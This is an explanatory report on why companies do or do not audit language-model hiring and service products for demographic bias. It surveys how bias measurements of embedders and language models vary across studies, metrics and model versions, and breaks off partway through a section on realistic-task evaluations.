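# Commercial incentives to audit AI products for demographic bias

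## Who builds, buys and is affected by products based on language models

Demographic bias in an AI product is a systematic difference in how it treats or describes people who differ in sex, race, age or similar traits. Commercial incentives to audit for this bias are the gains and losses that lead a company to test its product, or to avoid testing it. Many companies now face this choice because they build products on language models that other companies trained. Language models are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company that sells a hiring tool may never have seen the data its model learned from, but it still answers to its customers for what the tool does.

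*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart the links among about 9,700 organisations that make, finance, regulate or use AI. The links look more like a web than a line, and four positions in that web bear most directly on bias. A model developer trains a model and sells or releases it to others. An application builder builds a product on a model it did not train. A business customer buys that product and uses it on its own customers, applicants or staff. The affected person is whoever the product judges or serves, whether or not they pay for it. A firm can hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, develops models and runs ChatGPT.

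### A CV screener, from model to applicant

When a product uses a language model to sort job applications, the model's developer knows what went into the model and can retrain it, but knows much less about what happens afterwards. According to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), application builders receive the data on how people use their products. The company hosting the model also processes that data, but its customers often expect privacy. If the developer has released the model openly, anyone can in theory run it on their own machines, which makes usage data hard to gather at scale. If the product is biased, the developer mostly risks losing the builder's business, and hiring may be a small part of the developer's sales.

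A company that builds an application on a language model it did not train can still influence bias by changing the model, the instructions and the input. Eightfold AI, which sells recruitment software, describes in *AI-powered talent matching* how its engineers tried a variety of ready-trained language models and "picked the ones that work best". The company says that it designed fairness into the system, but the article gives no bias figures for the models compared. Employ trains no models for its Talent Fit feature. According to Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, Employ removes identifying details from a CV before the text leaves its systems, instructs the language model to disregard any remaining sign of race, age, gender or disability, and tests new models as they come out. Builders can lose contracts or be taken to court over bias. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday,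 a large seller of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The employer, as business customer, chooses the product and usually some of its settings. In the screening feature sold by Ashby, another recruitment-software company, the employer writes the criteria for a job and the built-in model checks each CV against them. A badly chosen criterion can exclude people even if the model is unbiased. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) write in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that employers often get a high-level summary of a tool from its vendor and cannot inspect the algorithm, but are liable if it discriminates.

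Job applicants can miss out on a job because of screening software, but they know the least about how it works. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, applicants can file complaints, contest decisions and sometimes opt out, but they don't know how opting out will affect their chances. They have no access to the scoring method, and some do not know that software is screening them.

Bias is hard to trace because nobody in this chain sees all of it. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a program for extracting facts from CVs may be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination once someone combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off. The same goes for prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of how such instructions introduce bias, observes that each organisation can see only the prompts it contributed. It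 cannot tell whether a bias came from its own wording, from wording added earlier in the chain, or from the two together. A builder who wants to know whether a different model would make the product fairer has to test the assembled product, probably with help from the employers who use it.

### What the embedder and the language model do

CV screeners can use two kinds of model. One is an embedding model, or embedder, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can find and compare them. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of their lengths. A list's length here means the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

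Suppose each list had only two numbers: (3, 4) for the job description, (4, 3) for one CV and (5, 0) for another. As vectors, all three have length 5. The first CV scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96 and the second (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.60, so the first ranks higher. Real embedders produce hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, and a recruiter could not say what any one of them stands for.

A builder can ask a language model for a verdict. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with fourteen models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one job posting and one candidate profile, and required it to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview.

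The two designs treat an applicant differently even without bias. With an embedder and a fixed shortlist, one person's chance depends on who else applied, and a tiny change in similarity can knock a CV off the shortlist. A language model that judges each profile separately has no quota, so it could pass nearly everyone.

Commercial products often combine methods. Eightfold AI feeds its embeddings into another model along with other measures, such as the overlap in skills and the progression of job titles. The company trained this model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and positions with known outcomes. Recruiters see a rating from 0 to 5 stars in half-star steps. Both the embedder and the record of earlier hiring decisions are possible sources of bias in such a product.

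### Service-quality bias and allocation bias

Service-quality bias is demographic bias in which the product works less well for some users. For example, speech recognition often has higher error rates for Black speakers, according to the UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026). If a bank used such a system on its telephone helpline, Black customers would have to repeat themselves more often and would be more likely to give up.

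Allocation bias is demographic bias in who receives a job, loan, home or other good that the product helps to assign. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) tested three embedders for this bias by simulating CV screening. They put different names, common among Black or white men or women, at the top of 554 CVs and measured how similar each CV was to job descriptions in nine occupations. They then shortlisted the top 10% for each job. An embedder converts the name into numbers along with the rest of the CV, so changing only the name can move a CV up or down the ranking. The shortlists favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

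Service-quality bias usually harms users of the product. The bank's caller is a customer who can complain or take the account elsewhere, so the bank bears some of the harm as lost business, and the builder may then lose a contract. Allocation bias often harms third parties who aren't paying customers. A CV screener can satisfy every recruiter who uses it while passing over qualified Black applicants, who have no business to take elsewhere. The employer loses something when it misses a good candidate, but it seldom finds out, because nobody records how well the people it rejected would have done.

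A product that works less well for some groups can also lead to unequal hiring. If it transcribes video interviews and then scores the transcripts, poor transcription of some accents can affect who gets hired.

### Bias audits by makers, buyers and outsiders

A bias audit is a planned test of a system for demographic bias. Who runs the audit strongly affects how much they can inspect and who gets to read the findings.

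Makers test their own products. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the auditing field, calls this a first-party audit. Internal teams have, in theory, the best access to the system and the best chance of getting a problem fixed, but companies do not typically publish what their teams find. One exception became public in 2018, when news outlets reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Makers also publish some tests voluntarily. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2025), written by four Eightfold employees, compares the accuracy and bias of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek with those of Eightfold's own product. The comparison is useful, but Eightfold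 has a commercial interest in the result.

A maker can also pay someone else to do the testing. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call this a second-party audit, where the second party is the contractor, not the buyer. Makers differ in how openly they share the results. Academic researchers paid by the candidate-screening company pymetrics examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their method and results. Critics still objected that pymetrics marketed this as a "third-party audit" when its employees were among the co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, released its auditor's report only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the findings. Ashby's auditor, FairNow, prepared its *Bias evaluation for Ashby’s Criteria Evaluation model* (2024) to the specifications of New York City's audit law. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation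 critical of the industry, argues that firms are selling audits without any agreed standard of what counts as harm, and that audits are therefore likely to become box-ticking exercises.

Buyers can run tests too. Unlike the maker, an employer can test the product on its own applicants, using its own criteria, and count who gets through. But it cannot look inside the product, and the demographic data it needs may be held by a job platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed that has no duty to share it.

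Outsiders with no contract, including academics, journalists and regulators, conduct third-party audits. Their standard method for testing hiring is the correspondence audit, which submits applications that are identical except for a demographic signal, usually the name. Economists first used it on human employers, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models. Independent researchers rarely get access to commercial screening products, so Wilson and Caliskan tested openly available embedders instead. Their results apply to a real product only to the extent that its other parts preserve the embedder's ranking. Regulators can get more access. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office audited AI recruitment software and issued nearly 300 recommendations.

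### Disparate impact and the impact ratio

Auditors of hiring tools often report their findings in a form that comes from disparate impact, a theory in American employment law. Under this theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The theory goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination.

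The impact ratio measures a group's disadvantage by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and a screener advances 30 men and 20 women, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The screener would have had to advance at least 24 women to reach 0.80.

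The rule is only a rule of thumb. With ten applicants of each sex, selecting 3 men and 2 women gives the same ratio of 0.67, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If the screener advanced 90 men and 80 women, the gap would again be ten percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.89, which passes. An employer that advances most applicants can therefore pass with a model that would fail at a stricter employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that the rules leave unclear whether to measure at screening, at interview or at the final hire.

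In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal job-discrimination law, violate the Constitution. As the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the conclusion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the statute.

### The claim that builders have reason to compare models

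*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies have a commercial incentive to test for bias. It says that companies building on language models and embedders "sell to varying demographics" and so "have strategic reasons to understand whether certain models are more biased than others" and how far bias varies among models. It concludes that a standardised comparison, which applies the same bias test in the same way to several models, has arguably never been more important.

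They offer this as a motive for their study but present no evidence about how companies behave. Their experiment instead measured how strongly nine embedders associate occupations with gendered words, and it found large differences.

The claim that companies sell to varied demographics leaves much about their incentives open, including who gains from knowing about bias. It fits service-quality bias well, because the varied people affected are mostly the paying customers. But companies that make CV screeners, such as Eightfold and Ashby, sell to employers, while the varied demographics are among the applicants. Applicants' interests affect the builder only through something like a lawsuit, a clause in a purchasing contract or a newspaper story.

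Someone also has to pay to audit a hiring product for demographic bias. The builder can choose among language models but may lack applicants to test the product on, while the employer has applicants but cannot inspect how the product works. Each may reasonably hope that another party will pay, or may prefer that nobody produce a document that a plaintiff could later obtain.

A comparison of models for bias may not be reliable enough to act on. Rakivnenko and colleagues caution that embedders might show bias differently depending on how businesses use them. A builder could pay for the comparison, switch to the model with the lowest bias score, and still get shortlists as lopsided as before.

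## How much models differ in measured bias

A builder gains from comparing models for bias only if the models differ enough to matter. Rakivnenko and colleagues compared nine embedding models from developers such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI, and found that some had bias scores more than ten times as high as others. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers measured bias.

### Nine embedders and a list of occupations

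The researchers started with nearly 60 occupations that have no gender by definition, such as nurse, clerk and financier. For each one they compared its similarity to the word "woman" with its similarity to the word "man", and then did the same with "girl" and "boy". Their paper gives no formula, but the most natural reading of the score is a difference between two cosine similarities:

score = cos(occupation, woman) − cos(occupation, man)

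A positive score means that the occupation lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Suppose an embedder produced lists of only two numbers, with (3, 4) for "woman", (4, 3) for "man" and (0, 5) for "nurse". All three have length 5. The similarity of "nurse" to "woman" is (0×3 + 5×4) / 25 = 0.80 and its similarity to "man" is (0×4 + 5×3) / 25 = 0.60, so its score is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

Most real scores were smaller. AI21's embedder ranged from about 0.035 for nurse to −0.020 for captain, and Voyage AI's from about 0.020 to −0.020. Amazon's Titan embedder ranged from about 0.150 for secretary to −0.100 for maestro. The Technical University of Darmstadt's msmarco-distilbert had the widest range, from about 0.500 to −0.200.

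The direction of the scores also varied. In Llama 2, Meta's text-generation model, every occupation had a positive score, meaning it was closer to the female words, and construction worker scored above 0.200. In Google's BERT-large, most occupations were closer to the male words. CEO was closer to the female words in the OpenAI and Llama 2 models, but was among the most male occupations in the embedder from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Sheriff was among that embedder's most female occupations, perhaps because the researchers had tested its Chinese-language version on English words.

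Llama 2's uniform result may have little to do with occupations. If "woman" lies closer than "man" to most words in the model, every occupation will score positive. Scoring unrelated words such as "table" or "Tuesday" would test this.

Some scores changed sign with the choice of gendered words. In Cohere's embedder, lawyer, accountant and cleaner were closer to "girl" than to "boy", but closer to "man" than to "woman". AI21's embedder showed the same kind of reversal for writer, manager and cleaner. Two testers who used different word pairs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about lawyers.

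Single words may also be a poor test of models that builders mostly use on longer passages. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) tested how closely word similarities from seven embedders, including the same Cohere model, match human ratings. It found that putting the words in simple prompts improves the match.

### Why a larger gap can reflect scale

Embedding models spread their similarity scores over different ranges. In the OpenAI forum post *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user of text-embedding-ada-002, one of the nine models, reported a similarity of 0.70 between a sentence about recession and one about tulips. The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* compares this model with its successors, the text-embedding-3 models, on the words "apple", "orange", "Facebook", "Jamaica" and "Australia". The average similarity between pairs was about 0.85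 in the old model and 0.43 in the new ones. A gap of 0.05 is therefore a larger share of the range in a model whose scores nearly all fall between 0.7 and 1 than in a model with a wider range.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that this kind of score is not comparable across models. When every list is scaled to length 1, the score for an occupation cannot exceed the distance between "woman" and "man". An embedder that places those two words close together can therefore produce only small scores, even if it strongly links occupations with gender.

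In the example above, scaling "woman" and "man" to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, apart. A second embedder gives (0, 5) for "woman", (5, 0) for "man" and (5, 12) for "nurse". The score for "nurse" is 12/13 − 5/13, or about 0.54, but "woman" and "man" are about 1.41 apart after the same scaling.

| | Score for nurse | Largest possible score | Share of the maximum |
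|---|---|---|---|
| First embedder | 0.20 | 0.28 | 71% |
| Second embedder | 0.54 | 1.41 | 38% |

The second embedder is more biased by raw score, and the first is more biased after division by the maximum.

Scale could plausibly change part of the 2024 ranking. Amazon's range of scores was about four and a half times as wide as AI21's. Schröder and colleagues measured the distance between male and female words in ten language models and got values from 0.198 to 1.123, a nearly sixfold difference, plus an outlier of 5.206. The outlier is impossible for lists of length 1, which can't be more than 2 apart, so the figures may come from unscaled lists. That makes them only a rough guide, but they suggest that scale alone might account for a gap like the one between Amazon and AI21.

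The ranges of msmarco-distilbert and Voyage AI differ by a factor of about 17, which would be harder to explain away, though scale may contribute even there. In a post on Voyage's forum, *VoyageAI Embeddings seem to be very similar for dis-similar documents*, a user reported that Voyage's similarities fell in a much more compressed range than those from OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service. That is one user's experience, but it gives a reason to doubt that Voyage's low scores mean low bias.

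Researchers have proposed several ways to put models' bias scores on one scale. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), an earlier draft of the Schröder paper, divides scores by the distance between the gendered words, as in the table above. An older method, the Word Embedding Association Test, subtracts one group of occupations' average score from another's and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result, called an effect size, always lies between −2 and 2.

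The effect size can be zero even when individual occupations are strongly gendered, if the associations balance out between the two groups. Schröder and colleagues tested one model with two sets of job titles and got a lower effect size for the set in which stereotypically male and female jobs were easier to tell apart. A builder could therefore change the ranking by choosing a different divisor, and no divisor is clearly the right one.

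Yadav encountered this problem with real models in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026). Yadav works for Randstad, a staffing company, but did not test its data or products. Yadav audited six embedding models on 99,000 short biographies from 28 professions. Within each profession, Yadav measured the average similarity between men's and women's biographies, on the theory that a less biased model would represent them more alike.

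The average was 0.776 for E5-Base, an openly available embedder, and 0.599 for a version produced by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output. By this measure distillation made the embedder much more biased, but the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign when Yadav shifted all the embeddings so that their average was zero, or removed the directions in which they varied most.

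Yadav still concludes that distillation increased bias, because a second test, which compares stereotyped with anti-stereotyped sentences, showed more bias about professions after distillation. But on that test's race questions, the original model had a small but statistically significant bias score of 0.0094, while the distilled version scored −0.0004. A builder concerned about race would therefore reach a different conclusion from one concerned about occupational stereotypes.

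Small differences can also look more certain than they are. An early version of Yadav's analysis treated hundreds of millions of pairs of biographies from a few thousand people as independent evidence, which made a difference of 0.0046 appear overwhelmingly significant. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given embedder, which a builder could run before comparing scores.

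### Shortlists of CVs

Counting who makes a shortlist avoids the problem of scale, because stretching or compressing all of a model's similarity scores doesn't change their order. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) describes a simulated CV screening with 571 job descriptions, 120 first names and more than three million comparisons between CVs and jobs. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. Wilson and Caliskan then tested whether each shortlist contained more of one group than chance would explain.

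Women's names were favoured in only 11.1% of the tests. Black men did worst, and in some comparisons the other group was favoured in every test. The gap between Black women and Black men was much larger than that between white women and white men, so separate averages for race and sex would have hidden which group did worst.

In the simulation, a CV from the right occupation was on average 0.0437 closer to a job description than a CV from another occupation. If other embedders behave similarly, a gender gap of 0.02, about the largest in Voyage's results, would be nearly half as large as that difference.

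The headline result also depended on choices unrelated to the model. The researchers first chose white names that were about five and a half times as common in online text as the Black names, to reflect the American population. Matching names by frequency in a different way could change whether white or Black names came out ahead in most tests. Shortening the CVs, which makes the name a larger part of the text, could raise the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

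The study is better evidence that embedders can be biased than that some are more biased than others. All three of its models descend from the same language model, Mistral-7B, and date from early 2024 or before.

### Tests of newer embedders

OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI now sell newer embedding models than those in the 2024 comparison. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover some of them, but are too narrow to show which is most biased.

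*What is in a name?* (2025) tested how much names affect the measured similarity between stories. Three of four commercial embedders rated a story with the opposite meaning but the same name, Alejandro, as closer to the original than the same story with different names. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the opposite story a similarity of 0.808 and the renamed one 0.741. Google's Gemini embedder correctly rated the renamed story as closer, at 0.864 compared with 0.848. These results show sensitivity to names in general, not a preference for one group, but the more sensitive an embedder is to names, the more any such preference can affect a ranking.

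*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used the same OpenAI model to embed the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts of applicants to a course of study. The researchers left out explicit demographic fields, but given one woman's file and one man's, a simple statistical model could still use the embeddings to tell which was which 99.6% of the time. Even if the embedder favours neither sex, a scoring model trained on past decisions could use this gender information to reproduce any bias in those decisions.

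Removing that information may also damage the product. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) notes that search embedders often score documents about men above otherwise similar documents about women. It traces the effect to a few components that also help the model match search terms.

### Eleven language models in police dispatch

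More recent comparisons of language models also find large differences, but the ranking depends heavily on the test cases. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to assign priorities to emergency calls, from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). They wrote two versions of each of 15 incidents. For religion and race, one version mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black suspect, and the other left this out. For gender, one version involved a woman and the other a man. The researchers then calculated the average change in priority between versions, ignoring its direction.

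DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest average shift, at 0.269 levels, and Llama 4 Maverick the smallest, at 0.033. This eightfold difference is measured on a common scale, so it avoids the problem with raw cosine gaps.

A single incident could still move a model a long way up the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with a score of 0.221. In a call about a man loitering near a monument, it assigned a lower priority when the man appeared Muslim, by 1.667 levels in English and 2.000 in Mandarin. With 15 incidents in two languages, those two results contribute (1.667 + 2.000) / 30, or 0.122, more than half of Claude's score.

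The choice of groups matters as much. Mistral Large scored higher overall than Llama 4 Maverick, 0.078 against 0.033, but most of its score came from religion. On gender and race alone, Mistral's average shift falls to about 0.016 and Llama's to 0.025, so the order reverses.

Language changed the size of the bias more than its direction, which reversed in only 3 of the 15 incidents when averaged over all the models. The average shift for gender was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while for race it was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. Race would therefore have looked like the bigger problem in an English-only test, and gender in a Mandarin-only test. A builder with customers in both languages would need to test in both, even if it used the same model for both.

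Almost all of the bias appeared in ambiguous calls. The average shift was 0.015 for violent incidents in progress, where the right priority was obvious, and 0.207 for the rest. If hiring models behave the same way, the differences between them would appear with borderline applicants, and a test that uses only very strong and very weak applicants would make every model look fair.

### Job adverts that trigger bias

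A business customer can change a model's bias without modifying the model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese company Recruit, tested six small language models that anyone can download in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Each model played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. The candidates had identical qualifications, and their profiles explicitly stated their sex or race.

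Half of the 40 adverts in the gender experiment used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". On average, women scored slightly lower than men for the competitive adverts (6.72 against 6.85) and higher for the collaborative ones (7.53 against 7.11). The difference between men's scores for the two sets was not statistically significant. The sets also had different job titles, but most of the effect on women's scores remained when the researchers hid the titles. Only three of the six models individually showed a statistically significant effect on women's scores.

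To test for racial bias, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of job adverts, with the same job title within each pair. One advert welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
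| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger falls as a penalty on non-white candidates. But white candidates had the lowest average under both wordings, so the "cultural fit" adverts mostly removed a lead that the inclusive adverts had given other candidates. Either way, a model's measured bias depended on the employer's wording. A builder that compared the models on one set of adverts might pick a model that does worse on its customers' adverts.

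The same study tested two recent embedders, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. Both placed the competitive adverts closer to male words than they placed the collaborative adverts, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 on a measure with a maximum of 2. Their results were much more alike than those of the nine embedders in the 2024 comparison, but two models are too few to show that embedders have converged.

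### What a builder could learn, and for how long

The audit by Gao and colleagues is the most relevant to builders of hiring software because it measures decisions about applicants. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a Black-associated name and one with a white-associated name. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, while Llama 3.1 8B advanced Black-named candidates 3.01 points more often. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a 1.6-point gap in favour of white names. Four of the models showed no clear racial gap, so a builder could have avoided most of this bias by choosing one of them.

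A model with no clear racial gap could still have a gender gap, and vice versa. Claude 3 Haiku had no clear racial gap, but its advancement rate was 5.80 points higher for women than for men, the largest gender gap in the audit. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a small racial gap and no clear gender gap.

Comparing groups only with each other can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with identical CVs that had no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the CV had a name, male or female. A Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score when the CV had a name. This would matter to a builder whose product removes names from some CVs but misses others, even if the model treated men and women alike.

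Results from one version of a model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, favoured white names. GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. A builder that switched from the first model to the second and relied on its old test would have had the direction of the bias wrong. Gao and colleagues see a general reversal between generations, but their panel contains only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a general trend is weaker than the evidence that individual results go out of date.

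A newer model is not necessarily less biased than its predecessor. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested sixteen openly available models on sentences that were identical except for the names of politicians, countries or companies. The main patterns, such as a preference for richer countries, persisted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, and the average size of the bias rose slightly, from 0.182 to 0.217. These biases do not concern job applicants, though, and developers may work harder to remove racial bias in hiring than bias about countries.

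Embedders raise the same problem. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, the makers of a tutoring chatbot reported that moving from ada-002 to the newer model lowered their similarity scores and changed their order. A change in order changes the shortlist, so an audit of the old embedder would no longer apply. Old results can remain useful where builders keep old models, and Microsoft offers ada-002 to business users on its *text-embedding-ada-002* page. But if a builder trains a model further, the measured bias can change even when the underlying model stays the same, as it did in Yadav's distilled versions.

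Even if a measured difference carries over to the finished product, a comparison is worth paying for only if the builder expects to keep the chosen model for a while or can repeat the test cheaply. Repeating it should cost much less than the first round if the builder keeps its test CVs, adverts and scoring rules. It could then reuse them to test each new model before switching, and to test its own retrained versions.

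## Whether a bias ranking holds for a given product

A builder who chooses the model with the lowest bias score assumes it will also be the least biased in the finished product. Researchers have checked this assumption by measuring the same models with both a standard bias test and something closer to real use. The two rankings often differ, and they match best when the test closely resembles the task.

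### Word associations and the applications built on them

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran an early check on word2vec and fastText, two older embedders that give each word a single fixed list of numbers. They measured each embedder's gender bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, for example by checking whether male words lay closer than female words to words about careers. They then built two kinds of application on each embedder, one to work out whom a pronoun refers to and one to detect hate speech on Twitter. They counted an application as biased if it worked worse for one group than another.

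To get enough data, the researchers made the embedders more or less biased and repeated both measurements each time. If the association test predicted bias in the applications, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. For the pronoun application, they did so moderately when the embedder was word2vec, but not when it was fastText. For the hate-speech detector, the association test did not consistently predict bias in either English or Spanish.

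The choice of embedder still affected the detector. With fastText, the detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful) was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. Recall (the share of hateful tweets that the detector caught) was 6 points lower for hate aimed at men with either embedder. A builder would therefore have had a reason to compare the two embedders if worried about false alarms, but not if worried about missed abuse.

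Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. An association test of whether words for women lie closer to words for the arts than to words for maths doesn't measure the same bias as a pronoun task in which the physician may be a woman. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the experiment with words from each application's test data. They found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, but little or none with others.

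In the experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, the association test predicted bias best for the pronoun application. A likely reason is that this application depends directly on how close a job title is to "he" or "she", while a hate-speech detector learns many other patterns from its training tweets. A CV screener that ranks applicants by similarity also depends directly on the embedder. A well-matched association test might therefore predict its bias better than it predicts a detector's, but neither study tested a CV screener.

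Different measures can also disagree about the same embedder. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) tried several on six openly available embedders for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. Using the association test, they found that some embedders linked age with responsibility, but they found no significant evidence that the embedders linked men with work and women with home. Another measure, direct bias, scores words by how far they lie along the main direction in which pairs such as "man" and "woman" differ. In one embedder, "colonel" scored as strongly male and "ballerina" as strongly female. Dwyer and colleagues concluded that no single measure fully captures bias and that firms need to evaluate it for each use. Their note is staff research and does not set rules for firms.

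A bias score is least informative when someone has already used it to correct the model. Dwyer and colleagues eliminated the direct bias in their embedders by removing the gender direction, but they could still train a simple model to predict from the corrected numbers whether a word had been male or female. They cite an earlier experiment in which such a model predicted correctly 88.8% of the time after the correction, down from 98% before it. A developer could therefore advertise a near-perfect direct-bias score for an embedder whose output a hiring model could still use to predict an applicant's sex.

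### How an embedder's bias passes into answers

Retrieval-augmented generation also uses an embedder, which finds a document related to the user's question. A language model then uses the document to write an answer. A support chatbot can work this way, with the company's help pages as the documents.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested such systems with questions like "Who is a famous athlete?", to which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer. Their score runs from −1, if every answer is a man, to +1, if every answer is a woman. They trained many versions of a small embedder called GTE-base to favour documents about women to different degrees, and connected 20 of them to each of six language models. In every case the bias of the whole system rose in a roughly straight line with the bias of the embedder:

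system bias = s × embedder bias + language model's own bias + other effects

With Llama 3.1 8B, the original embedder scored −0.25 and the whole system −0.62. The system reached zero when the embedder scored +0.38. A line through those two points has a slope of 0.62 / 0.63, so s, the system's sensitivity to the embedder, is about 1. The line implies that a perfectly neutral embedder would leave the system at about −0.37. A builder who chose the most neutral embedder would therefore have chosen badly, because the best one favoured women enough to offset the language model's preference for men.

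The researchers ran a similar experiment with political questions and found that the best embedder depended heavily on the language model. The best one for Llama 3.1 405B was almost neutral, with a score of 0.04, while the best one for Mistral 7B leaned strongly towards conservative documents, with a score of 0.53. The same calculation gives a slope of about 1.0 for the Llama system and 0.54 for the Mistral system, so a difference between two embedders would matter about half as much in a product built on Mistral as in one built on Llama.

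Kim and colleagues measured embedder bias differently from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used general word lists, while Kim and colleagues counted whom the retrieved documents were about, using the same questions and documents as in the finished system. Kim and colleagues were therefore already testing the embedder on the product's own task, so it is less surprising that their embedder score predicted the product's bias.

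The linear relationship may not hold as well across unrelated embedders, because all 20 tested were altered versions of the same one, although a check with a second embedder, E5-base, gave similar results. The tested systems also retrieved only one document per question, while commercial systems often retrieve several. A builder can learn little from a preference for famous men about how the system would treat a woman who asks for help with her account.

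### Short tests and realistic writing tasks

Some bias tests for language models are also quick to run but unlike anything a customer does. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) started with a common short test, giving a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measuring how likely the next word was to be male or female. They then asked for three longer pieces of writing about people in the same 40 occupations: a bedtime story, a profile of an imaginary user for product designers, and a paragraph for someone learning English. They call these realistic tasks RUTEd evaluations, short for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

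They scored each task in three ways. In the formulas below, m and f are the probabilities that the model makes a person in a given occupation male or female, and s and a are the probabilities that it follows or goes against the stereotype for that occupation. Each score is an average over all occupations.

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

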